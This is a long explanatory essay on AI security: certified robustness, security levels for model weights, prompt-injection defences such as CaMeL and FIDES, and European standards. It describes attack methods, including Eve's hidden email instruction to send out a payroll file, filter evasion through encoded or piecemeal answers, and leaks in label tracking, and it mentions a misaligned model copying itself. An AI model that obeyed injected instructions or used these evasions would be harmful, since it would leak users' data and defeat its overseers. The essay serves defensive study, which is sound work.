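Suppose the loss is 1 when an output breaks the policy and 0 when it doesn't. The average loss is then the failure rate in ordinary use. A worst loss of 0 means that no input available to the attacker makes the model break the policy, which is the formal security claim. A model that fails on exactly one of a million equally likely requests has an average loss of 0.000001 and a worst loss of 1.

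Much of the work on guardrails reduces the average loss. Qi and colleagues describe how companies collect a large set of forbidden requests from red teams and train the model to refuse them. This training lowers the loss on requests like those in the set, but the set is fixed, and an attacker can look for requests unlike anything in it.

A well-known attempt to train for the worst case came from image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a model mislabel it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began by specifying an "attack model", a set Δ of changes that the attacker may make to each picture. They then looked for weights that minimise

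E<sub>(*x*,*y*)~*D*</sub> [max<sub>δ ∈ Δ</sub> *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)]

where *y* is the correct label. This is a mixture of the two quantities above, since the attacker chooses the worst change δ, but the starting pictures still come from *D*.

Nobody could compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so they approximated it with an attack called projected gradient descent. The attack starts from a random allowed change and repeatedly takes a small step in a direction that increases the loss. If a step goes outside Δ, the attack moves back to the nearest allowed change. A model trained on the resulting pictures read more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figure was 46%.

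Those percentages are upper limits on what the models could guarantee, because a better attack might have found changes that this one missed. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that the attack missed little. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, the final losses were all close together. They acknowledged that a few isolated changes with a much higher loss could still exist. Defences that pass their designers' own tests often fail against attackers who adapt to them.

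### Rare failures, repeated attempts and clean tests

Suppose a chatbot breaks its policy on one request in a million, chosen at random. An ordinary user who sends 20 requests a day would wait about 137 years, on average, to see a failure. An attacker who knows which request triggers the failure needs one attempt. An attacker who knows only that such a request exists, and tries requests at random, needs about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of finding one. The same chatbot can therefore be very reliable for the user, fairly hard for one attacker to break and easy for another.

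Repetition matters too. If an attack works with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The chance passes 50% at 69 attempts and reaches 95% at about 300. To keep it below 1% over 100 attempts, a developer has to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.01%.

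Treating attempts as independent is a strong assumption. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating a prompt that failed is useless. If the attacker learns from each refusal and rewrites the prompt, later attempts may work more often than the first. Limiting the number of attempts helps either way, provided the attacker cannot open more accounts. If one success is enough to do serious harm, a developer who reports an attack success rate of 1% should also report how many attempts an attacker can make.

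Suppose a tester sends 3,000 random requests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>3,000</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.001. The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a system with a higher rate would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately the same bound. To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million tests without a failure.

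This bound applies only to requests drawn in the same way as those in the test. The 0.1% bound can be correct even if the system has a trigger that works every time, because a random sample is very unlikely to include one particular string of words. Sending more random requests does little to fix this. A tester can search for triggers as an attacker would, but a failed search is evidence only about the methods and effort used. A claim about every input in *X*<sub>*C*</sub> requires a proof.

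### A claim that researchers can prove

Researchers can prove a claim of this kind for some image classifiers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to turn any classifier *f* into a "smoothed" classifier *g*. To label a picture, *g* makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, runs *f* on them, and returns the most common label. The policy is that the label must not change. The attacker may know everything about the system and alter the picture in any way, as long as the total size of the change stays below a radius *R*.

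The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that *f* gives the most common label to a noisy copy, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the label of *g* cannot change within the radius

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ<sup>-1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>-1</sup>(*p*<sub>B</sub>))

Here Φ<sup>-1</sup>(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve to its left. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the two points are 2.326 and −2.326, so *R* = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel, on a scale where 1 is the full range of brightness. A change of size 1.0 could turn one pixel from black to white, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels each, out of 255.

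To prove the formula, Cohen and colleagues considered every classifier that would give the same probabilities and found the one most vulnerable to the attacker's change. With two labels, this classifier divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. A change of size *d* then reduces the probability of the top label from *p*<sub>A</sub> to Φ(Φ<sup>-1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − *d*/σ). In the example, a change of 0.5 lowers it from 99% to about 91%, and a change of 1.0 lowers it to about 63%. It reaches 50% at 1.16, where the other label can win. The proof requires no assumptions about how *f* works, so it applies to networks far too complicated to analyse directly. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

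The program has to estimate the probabilities because nobody knows them exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on *p*<sub>A</sub>, allowing a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. The arithmetic is the same as for the clean test run. If all *n* copies get the same label, the lower bound at that confidence is 0.001<sup>1/*n*</sup>, so it takes 688 copies with the same label to support a *p*<sub>A</sub> of 0.99. Random tests can support a claim about chosen inputs here because the defender adds the noise and the theorem connects noisy copies to every small change to the input.

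Certifying one picture from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took 110 seconds. The smoothed classifier labelled 49% of the test pictures correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The share fell to 37% at a radius of 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. More noise allows a larger radius but makes pictures harder to recognise. The noise level that worked best for a radius of 0.5 gave 67% accuracy on unaltered pictures, while the level that worked best for 3.0 gave 44%.

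The certificate leaves a good deal out:

- It guarantees that the label stays the same, and a wrong label can stay the same too.
- An attacker who rotates the picture slightly may change many pixels by more than *R* allows, although a person would hardly notice.
- The certificate covers one picture at a time, so an attacker who can submit any picture may choose one without a certificate.
- The program abstains if the vote is too close. An attacker can make small changes that force it to abstain often, which harms availability.

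Researchers have since removed some of these restrictions. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions of smoothing for rotations, for attacks that change a limited number of pixels, for poisoned training data and for groups of learning agents. The method in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with calculation. It certifies more images than standard smoothing and is nearly ten times faster.

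*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids the random noise by using a network whose output can never change by more than its input does. If such a network gives a picture a score of 0.8, where a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "not a cat", no change to the picture smaller than 0.8 can reverse the answer. Unlike a certificate from smoothing, which has a small chance of being wrong, this one is certain. Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million weights, partly because the layers that preserve distances took a lot of computation to train. *LipNeXt* introduced a way to train them with less computation and reached one to two billion weights. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 was up to 8% better than that of earlier networks of the same type.

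Chatbots remain much harder to certify. As *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes, smoothing was designed for classification, in which a model chooses from a fixed list of labels. A chatbot can answer in countless ways, many of which mean the same thing. The attacker also has no reason to stay close to a harmless prompt, so a certificate for small changes to "How do I bake bread?" would be little use against someone who writes a completely different question.

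### Security levels for model weights

An attacker who wants to copy a model's weights can also bribe an employee, tamper with hardware before delivery or break into a building. No theorem covers all of these methods. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), instead defines five security levels by the attackers that a system should stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated which attackers could use each one.

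| Level | Attackers | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Likely stop them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Likely stop most attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Likely stop them |
| SL4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Likely stop most operations |
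| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | Plausibly stop most operations |

Each level corresponds to a class *C* in the formal statement, and the classes are nested, since each category of attacker has all the abilities of the one below. The policy is that nobody copies the weights without permission. The measure is vague because "likely" and "most" have no numbers attached. RAND's estimates of what attackers can do apply to a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of a theft rises if many groups try. The levels cover only theft, so a company could meet SL5 and still run a chatbot that anyone can jailbreak. They do not apply to open-weight models.

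For each level, RAND lists the measures it considers the minimum. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. An auditor can check whether a company has these measures, but having them is only indirect evidence that the attackers would fail. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible".

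An industry group has since tried to make SL5 more precise. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with state help and a budget of up to $1 billion. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft would keep the weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connections, and physically limit how fast data can leave each enclave. Engineers can check such a limit with simple arithmetic. For example, copying a one-terabyte model over a link that carries one megabit per second would take about 93 days.

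Other parts of the draft are less settled. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, but say the best available methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. They count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself as a kind of insider threat, but the draft has no measures specific to it. They doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) goes further, arguing that SL5 is beyond private firms because only a government can provide the necessary counterintelligence and because companies pay for protection that mostly benefits everyone else.

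The leading developers have been less specific about the level they have reached. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, could only estimate the companies' levels because they were not public. Anthropic has its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASL), which covers misuse as well as theft, so its ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced the ASL-3 measures for its model Claude Opus 4, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, promises to maintain or improve them. The policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry once models can, for example, replace a company's own researchers, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It expects its current protections to keep working against individuals and small teams,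 but gives no guarantee, because attackers continually adapt.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scheme from weights to the techniques that make models better. It defines five similar levels and lists 44 ways to steal these techniques. Limits on data transfer would protect them much less than they protect weights, since an employee can reveal some techniques in a short conversation.

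### What no general method can decide

Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no program can decide, for every system and policy described to it, whether the formal claim holds, even when the systems are of a fairly simple kind. They modelled a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or other object, and entries such as "read" or "own". Commands change the table if certain entries are present. For example, the owner of a file might give another user permission to read it. They considered whether any sequence of commands could put a given permission where it did not belong. They called the absence of such a leak "safety", although it is a security property in the sense used here.

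"Protection in Operating Systems" (1976) showed that a suitable set of commands can make a table of permissions imitate any computer program, so that a permission leaks exactly when the program halts. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will halt, so no procedure can decide, for every set of commands, whether a permission can leak.

The result assumes that commands can create new rows and columns without limit and that one command can make several changes at once. If each command makes only one elementary change, a program can always find the answer. A program can also find it if commands cannot create rows or columns, because the number of possible tables is then finite, although checking them might take far too long. In the general case, no single method works for every system, but engineers can still prove that a particular system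 is secure, and they can make the proof easier by choosing a simpler design.

More recent theorems concern filters that check what a model reads or writes. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), David Glukhov, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues considered a filter that has to judge from an output's meaning whether it is harmful. Since a model can write programs, a perfect filter would have to predict what any program will do, which is undecidable for the same reason as Turing's problem. More practically, they noted that a user can ask the model to write its answer in a code the user can reverse, so that the filter sees only harmless-looking characters. This works if the model is capable enough to use the code and the filter allows text it cannot read. A user can also ask for a forbidden answer in pieces that are each permissible, then combine them.

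Sarah Ball, Greg Gluch and colleagues proved related results in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). For some models, an attacker can write harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell apart from harmless ones. The filter has less computing power than the model, so the attacker can hide the request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. The researchers also proved a similar limit for filters on outputs in certain settings. Both proofs rely on standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions. The results show that such models exist, but not that every chatbot is one.

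These theorems apply to policies about what a text means. The email assistant's policy is about where a message goes, so a short program outside the model can check the address against a list, regardless of what the message says or what caused the model to send it.

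## Systems built so that a misled model cannot do the forbidden thing

Suppose Alice asks an assistant that can read her email and send files to send Bob the file he requested by email this morning. Eve has also emailed Alice, with an instruction in tiny white letters to send Eve the payroll file. The model receives Alice's request and both emails as one stream of text. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) says that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model obey one part of such a stream and treat the rest as data. Developers can train the model to resist Eve's instruction, and they can also build the system around it so that the payroll file doesn't reach Eve even if the model follows her instruction.

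Training lowers the share of attacks that succeed but does not make any attack impossible. Google, which trains its models on known attacks, says that prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over. In a test of a banking agent in *The Same Zero* (2026), warnings in the model's instructions cut the attack success rate from 4.3% to 1.9%, but an attacker would still have an even chance of succeeding within about 36 independent attempts.

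### Taking away permissions

Least privilege is an old rule of computer security that each part of a system should get only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that only summarises email doesn't need a tool for sending files, and without one it can't send files to an attacker, even if it is misled into trying.

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Its attacks are prompt injections. One defence, the tool filter, has the model choose at the start which tools it needs, then removes the rest. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) found in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that 20 attacks succeeded against an agent with this filter, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent. In *The Same Zero*, none of 576 attacks on banking tasks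 succeeded against an agent with the filter, but the agent completed only 25% of its tasks, down from 87%.

Google applies least privilege to websites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a browser agent that may read only sites related to its task and may click or type on only some of them. An agent shopping for T-shirts would have no access to the user's bank. A model selects the relevant sites without access to the web pages, so text on a page cannot directly influence the selection. Google began with a simpler version that keeps a single list of sites the agent may both read and act on.

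Removing tools doesn't help Alice much, because her request requires both reading email and sending a file. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, if an agent can send email, an injected instruction can make it leak sensitive data in a plausible message. To stop Eve, the system must distinguish between two uses of the same tool.

### Separating reading from acting

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six ways to build such an agent, each of which gives up some flexibility. The table applies them to Alice's assistant.

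| Pattern | How the assistant works | What Eve can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of commands and never sees the results | Nothing through the model, which never reads her email |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the sequence of tool calls before it reads any email | Change details that the plan leaves open, such as the text of a message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and returns something harmless, such as yes or no | Change the answer about her own email |
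| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the emails, and a model with tools handles the results by name without seeing them | Change the results, such as an address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and uses other models to read the emails | Change the results, as above |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes up the results | Hide instructions in the results, since this pattern guards against hostile text in the request |

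Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email assistant should lose little by planning first, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger writes. The loss is larger on benchmarks that include other kinds of work. Costa and colleagues tested an agent that stores every tool result under a name and never shows the model the contents. No attack truly succeeded, but the agent completed about 47% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an ordinary agent. Both figures weight the four settings equally.

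The dual large language model (LLM) pattern comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). The model without tools can read the emails and report Bob's address, so the agent can do more than an agent that hides everything. But Eve can say in an email that Bob has a new address and give her own. The assistant then follows Alice's plan exactly and sends the file to Eve.

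### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this weakness in 2025 and addressed it with CaMeL, which combines the dual LLM pattern with a record of where each piece of data came from. According to Willison and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), Alice's request would go through five steps.

1. A planning model reads Alice's request, and no emails, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
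2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Eve cannot add a line to it, because the planning model never sees her message.
3. When the program needs something from the emails, the interpreter passes them to a reading model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values takes on their labels.
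5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the call and its labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

The program might look like this:

```
emails   = get_emails(date="today")
filename = ask_reader("Which file does Bob want?", emails)
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", emails)
send_file(to=address, file=get_file(filename))
```

Suppose the policy for `send_file` requires that the recipient's address come from Alice or her contacts, and that the recipient be allowed to read the file. If Eve's message tricks the reading model into returning her address, that address is labeled as coming from the inbox, so the interpreter blocks the call or asks Alice to approve it. If Alice typed Bob's address herself, Eve can still try to change the file name to that of the payroll file. The interpreter blocks this too, unless Bob is allowed to read the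 payroll file, in which case the policy permits the call and he receives the wrong file.

In the formal claim set out earlier, the attackers are everyone who can put text into the data that tools return, and the unauthorised states are those that follow a forbidden tool call. The guarantee holds even if Eve misleads the reading model, as long as the labels, interpreter and policy are correct. It also assumes that Alice's request is trustworthy. If she copies hostile text from a website into the request, the planning model will read it.

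Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark", but in later tests it left many ordinary tasks unfinished. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It completed 32 of 48 runs with the policies off and 18 with them on. With the policies on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

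Better tool documentation can reduce the number of failed tasks. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that agents needed a description of each tool's output format to complete a reasonable share of tasks. Other failures come from the policy itself. If Alice asks the assistant to read a letter and pay whatever bill it contains, the task requires following outside instructions, and the system has no general way to tell a real bill from a forged one.

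A perfect score on AgentDojo may also be weaker evidence for the policies than it seems. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, and found that in 97 of them the attack needs a tool call or file that the agent's plan would never include. Planning before reading is generally enough to stop those attacks, so only the other 47 combinations test the policy checks much.

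### Noninterference

Computer scientists had a strict definition of isolation long before anyone built such agents. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called one group of users noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Let *w* be the sequence of all commands that anyone gives the system, and *w* − *G* the same sequence without the commands from group *G*. Let out<sub>*u*</sub>(*w*) be what user *u* sees afterwards. Then *G* does not interfere with group *G′* if, for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *G′*,

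out<sub>*u*</sub>(*w*) = out<sub>*u*</sub>(*w* − *G*)

The test is whether anyone in *G′* would see a difference if everything *G* did were deleted. The definition covers both integrity and confidentiality. If *G* is Eve and *G′* is Bob, it means Eve cannot alter anything Bob receives. If *G* is the payroll department and *G′* is Eve, it means Eve learns nothing about what the department did.

An assistant that met this definition for every pair of people would be nearly useless. If Alice asks it to send Bob a summary of today's emails, and one of them is from Eve, that email should affect what Bob sees. Designers therefore have to decide which influences to forbid.

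### FIDES and information-flow labels

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, puts two labels on each piece of data. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label can be a list of people who may read the data. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is, and only people on every list may read it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Priya has sent Alex a preview of sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them yet, has emailed Alex to ask about them. An agent that has read both emails could easily include the figures in a reply to Marco. But Alex is the only person on both lists, so the agent cannot send that reply without approval.

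Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The integrity policy lets the agent take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. The confidentiality policy lets the agent send data only to people permitted to read it. The confidentiality policy limits what a successful injection can leak, but only the integrity policy stops Eve from getting the assistant to send harmless text to the wrong person.

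CaMeL plans the whole task in advance, whereas FIDES lets its planning model choose one tool call at a time. To keep Eve's text from influencing those choices, FIDES puts untrusted results into named variables whose contents the planning model cannot see. The planning model can have a separate model without tools answer a question about a variable, and can limit the form of the answer. If Alice says, "If anyone asks for the sales report today, send it to Bob," the planning model needs only a yes or a no. Eve can force a yes, so that Bob gets a report nobody asked for, but she cannot choose the file or the recipient.

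The confidentiality guarantee is weaker than noninterference. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which rules out copying secret data into a public place but allows people to infer secrets from the agent's actions. If the assistant sends Carol a calendar invitation only when the payroll file lists a bonus for her, she learns about the bonus from the invitation. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret, which Costa and colleagues judged too restrictive.

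No attack in AgentDojo got FIDES to break its policies when they were on. Under those policies, FIDES completed about 50% of the tasks with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent without policies. Most of the loss came from the model's trouble with hidden variables, since FIDES completed only 61% even with the policies off. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, did better, completing 68% of the travel tasks under the policies, compared with 41% for GPT-4o.

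Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. Their perfect security score is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but the evaluation didn't test whether a developer who hasn't seen the attacks would label the right fields.

### Later designs and first products

Tracking labels correctly is difficult. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL relabels a variable only when the program changes it. A program can therefore leak a secret by leaving a variable unchanged, because the variable keeps its public label while its value reveals which path the program took. They also found a leak in the loop that makes CaMeL try again after an error. Each attempt can reveal one bit, which is whether the policy blocked it, so an attacker who can cause many attempts could recover a whole secret.

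To rule out such mistakes, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and used the proof checker Lean to prove that every program in the language satisfies a version of noninterference. Their theorem allows for the randomness of language models and ignores what an attacker could learn from whether a program finishes. Their agent, Randori, completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, about as many as CaMeL with its policies off. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded.

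Randori completes more tasks partly because its planner can "endorse" data, which means marking a particular untrusted value as acceptable for a particular use. It does this before the agent reads any outside text. Without endorsement, task completion with one model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 75% to 63%. Endorsement also explains the two successful attacks, in which the user told the agent to pay according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced.

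Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with rules about whole programs. For example, a company might require the assistant to get a manager's approval before it sends any payroll file. Their system follows every path through the planned program before the program runs. If one path sends the file without approval, the system rejects the program and shows that path to the planning model, which can then repair the plan. The analysis simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

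*Kairos* (2026) enforces its rules where the agent's actions reach the outside world, and holds some of those actions back. On a set of open-ended tasks without attacks, the agent completed 51.7% with this protection and 53.3% without it. Under attack, it completed 37.1% with protection and 55.5% without. In ordinary use, the protection reduced task completion much less than CaMeL's did, although the tests used different tasks.

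Microsoft has begun to put FIDES into products. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version in Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. In its example, an agent reads a public bug report with a hidden instruction to post the contents of a secret file in a public comment. The system lets the agent open the file but then blocks the comment because the conversation contains private data. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot CLI, also has an experimental version, with rules for only some of its tools.

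Google's Chrome agent uses a looser form of the idea. A second model, which Parker calls the User Alignment Critic, receives a description of each proposed action but no unfiltered web content, and can veto the action. This makes the critic harder to mislead than the model that reads the page. But the veto still depends on a model's judgement, so it makes harmful actions less likely, not impossible. Chrome also has some fixed checks, such as a rule that restricts model-written web addresses to known public ones.

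### Where the guarantee ends

Someone has to write the policy, and a small omission can leave a gap in it. The security check in *The Same Zero* looked for recipients in fields with names such as "recipient", "to" and "email", but AgentDojo's email tool calls its fields "recipients", "cc" and "bcc". If Alice's assistant had the same mismatch, Eve could receive a blind copy without any check on her address.

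Labels can be wrong as well. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, if a developer forgets to label a tool, data from that tool count as trusted and public. Microsoft also describes labels for GitHub that mark everything in a private repository as trusted, which would include an instruction that an employee pasted there from a hostile website.

Some developers have a model write or interpret the security rules. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems in which a second model writes the policy from the user's request. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google's platform for business agents now checks tool calls against the user's intent and rules written in plain language. This saves people from writing code for every tool, but the guarantee is only as reliable as the model that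 writes or interprets the rules.

A system that asks the user about blocked actions also depends on the user's attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This suggests that Alice might approve Eve's address out of habit, although it doesn't show that users are careless, because most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands. Labels can help by reducing the number of prompts and showing where the address came from. But even a careful user can miss some attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention secrets encoded in characters that don't appear on the screen.

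Eve can also do harm through text alone. If Alice asks for a summary of her inbox, Eve's hidden instruction can make the reading model leave out an urgent message or report that a meeting has moved. The system allows the assistant to show Alice summaries, so she sees the false one and misses the meeting. A stricter policy could keep untrusted text out of the summary, but then the assistant could not summarise email from strangers.

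CaMeL and FIDES do not protect against Alice herself, because both treat her request as trusted. If she asks the assistant how to build a bomb, it can answer without calling a tool, and the labels do not block the answer. Developers who want the model to refuse still have to rely on training and on filters that classify text by its meaning.

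## What standards and laws require of developers

Most European, American and Chinese standards and laws that apply to AI security list precautions and leave developers to decide how secure the result has to be. For example, a company that wants to sell Alice's email assistant in Europe can follow a European standard on AI security, and several EU laws may apply to the assistant or to the model inside it. But no rule there requires the company to use a design like CaMeL or FIDES, or to show that an attacker cannot make the assistant send out a payroll file.

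### The European standard

The most detailed of them is EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted in December 2025. It treats AI security as "a subset of cybersecurity", so it covers protecting AI systems from threats such as poisoned training data and prompt injection. A medical model that gives some patients worse advice because of an accidental bias is mostly outside its scope.

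According to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British trade body techUK, ETSI's standard builds on a British government code of practice and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies have to follow it only if a law or a customer's contract requires it.

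The standard has 13 principles across five phases of a system's life. They contain 72 numbered provisions, the same number that ETSI (2025) announced for an earlier version. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain "shall" and 23 contain only "should".

| Phase | Principles | Example of a "shall" | Example of a "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
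| Design | Train staff; design for security; manage threats; keep humans responsible | Assess the AI risks of any external component | Tell users which uses are prohibited |
| Development | Protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test | Keep an inventory of assets | Use independent security testers |
| Deployment | Inform and support users | Tell users how the system uses and stores their data | Help users during and after an incident |
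| Maintenance | Provide updates; monitor behaviour | Log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs for breaches and anomalies |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models properly | Securely delete data when retiring a model | None |

A company can therefore conform without hiring an outside tester, and without reading the logs that it has to keep.

### Many processes and one result

Most of the 49 requirements are for processes that developers must follow, such as keeping an audit trail, testing each release, and publishing a policy that explains how outsiders can report a vulnerability. An assessor can check these by asking for the documents. But the standard sets no pass mark for the tests, so a developer meets the testing requirement whether it measures an attack success rate of 5% or 0.001%.

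Some provisions require specific controls. Developers who share model components must publish a cryptographic hash of each one, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Bob can then check that the weights he downloaded are the ones the developer released, as long as Eve cannot also replace the published hash. Another provision applies least privilege, which limits a system's permissions on other systems to those it needs. Alice's assistant would still keep its tool for sending files, because it needs one.

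Provision 5.1.2-2 differs in requiring a result. Developers and operators (the businesses that deploy or maintain a system) must ensure that its design and implementation "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Unlike the formal claim, this wording does not specify a class of attackers or the states they must not reach, and it allows no small probability of failure. If the provision is read literally, one successful prompt injection would breach it, and few developers of assistants that read strangers' email could comply. Almost any serious attempt at defence would satisfy a loose reading.

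The literal reading is hard to reconcile with provision 5.1.3-4, in which ETSI warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after developers apply controls. Operators largely decide how much risk remains. Provision 5.1.3-1.3 requires them to apply controls to the risks they have identified, but lets them weigh the cost against their "corporate risk tolerance". Under Guide 51, by contrast, society judges which risks are tolerable. A hospital that accepts a high risk of leaks to save money could conform to ETSI's provision, even though its patients would bear most of the harm.

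Provision 5.1.4-5 recommends, but does not require, that developers and operators make users aware of prohibited uses. A recommendation makes sense in a security standard because a notice does not stop an attacker. The standard also does not require developers to prohibit any use. It mentions guardrails only in a definition and in a recommendation about what to document, so a chatbot that gives bomb instructions to anyone who asks could conform to it.

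### Checking conformity

ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, covers how to assess a system against these provisions. In January 2026 techUK described it as still in development. ETSI had already written a similar pair of documents for connected consumer devices such as cameras and smart speakers. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* describes the second as a common method for checking devices against the first, and quotes Germany's cybersecurity agency on its main benefit, comparable results from different testers.

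Under that older method, the manufacturer states which provisions a device meets and explains how. An assessor checks the explanation, tests the device, and gives a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. This works well for a rule such as the ban on shared default passwords, because an assessor can compare the passwords on two new devices. Many provisions of the AI standard are just as easy to check. For 5.1.2-2, however, the assessor needs to know which attacks to try, how many times to try them, and how many successes are too many. If each assessor decides this alone, laboratories could reach different verdicts on the same assistant.

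AI systems also change after an assessor has checked them. In January 2026, ETSI published a separate specification, TS 104 008, for the EU AI Act. CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* (2026) describes it as a framework for repeated audits of systems that change over time.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

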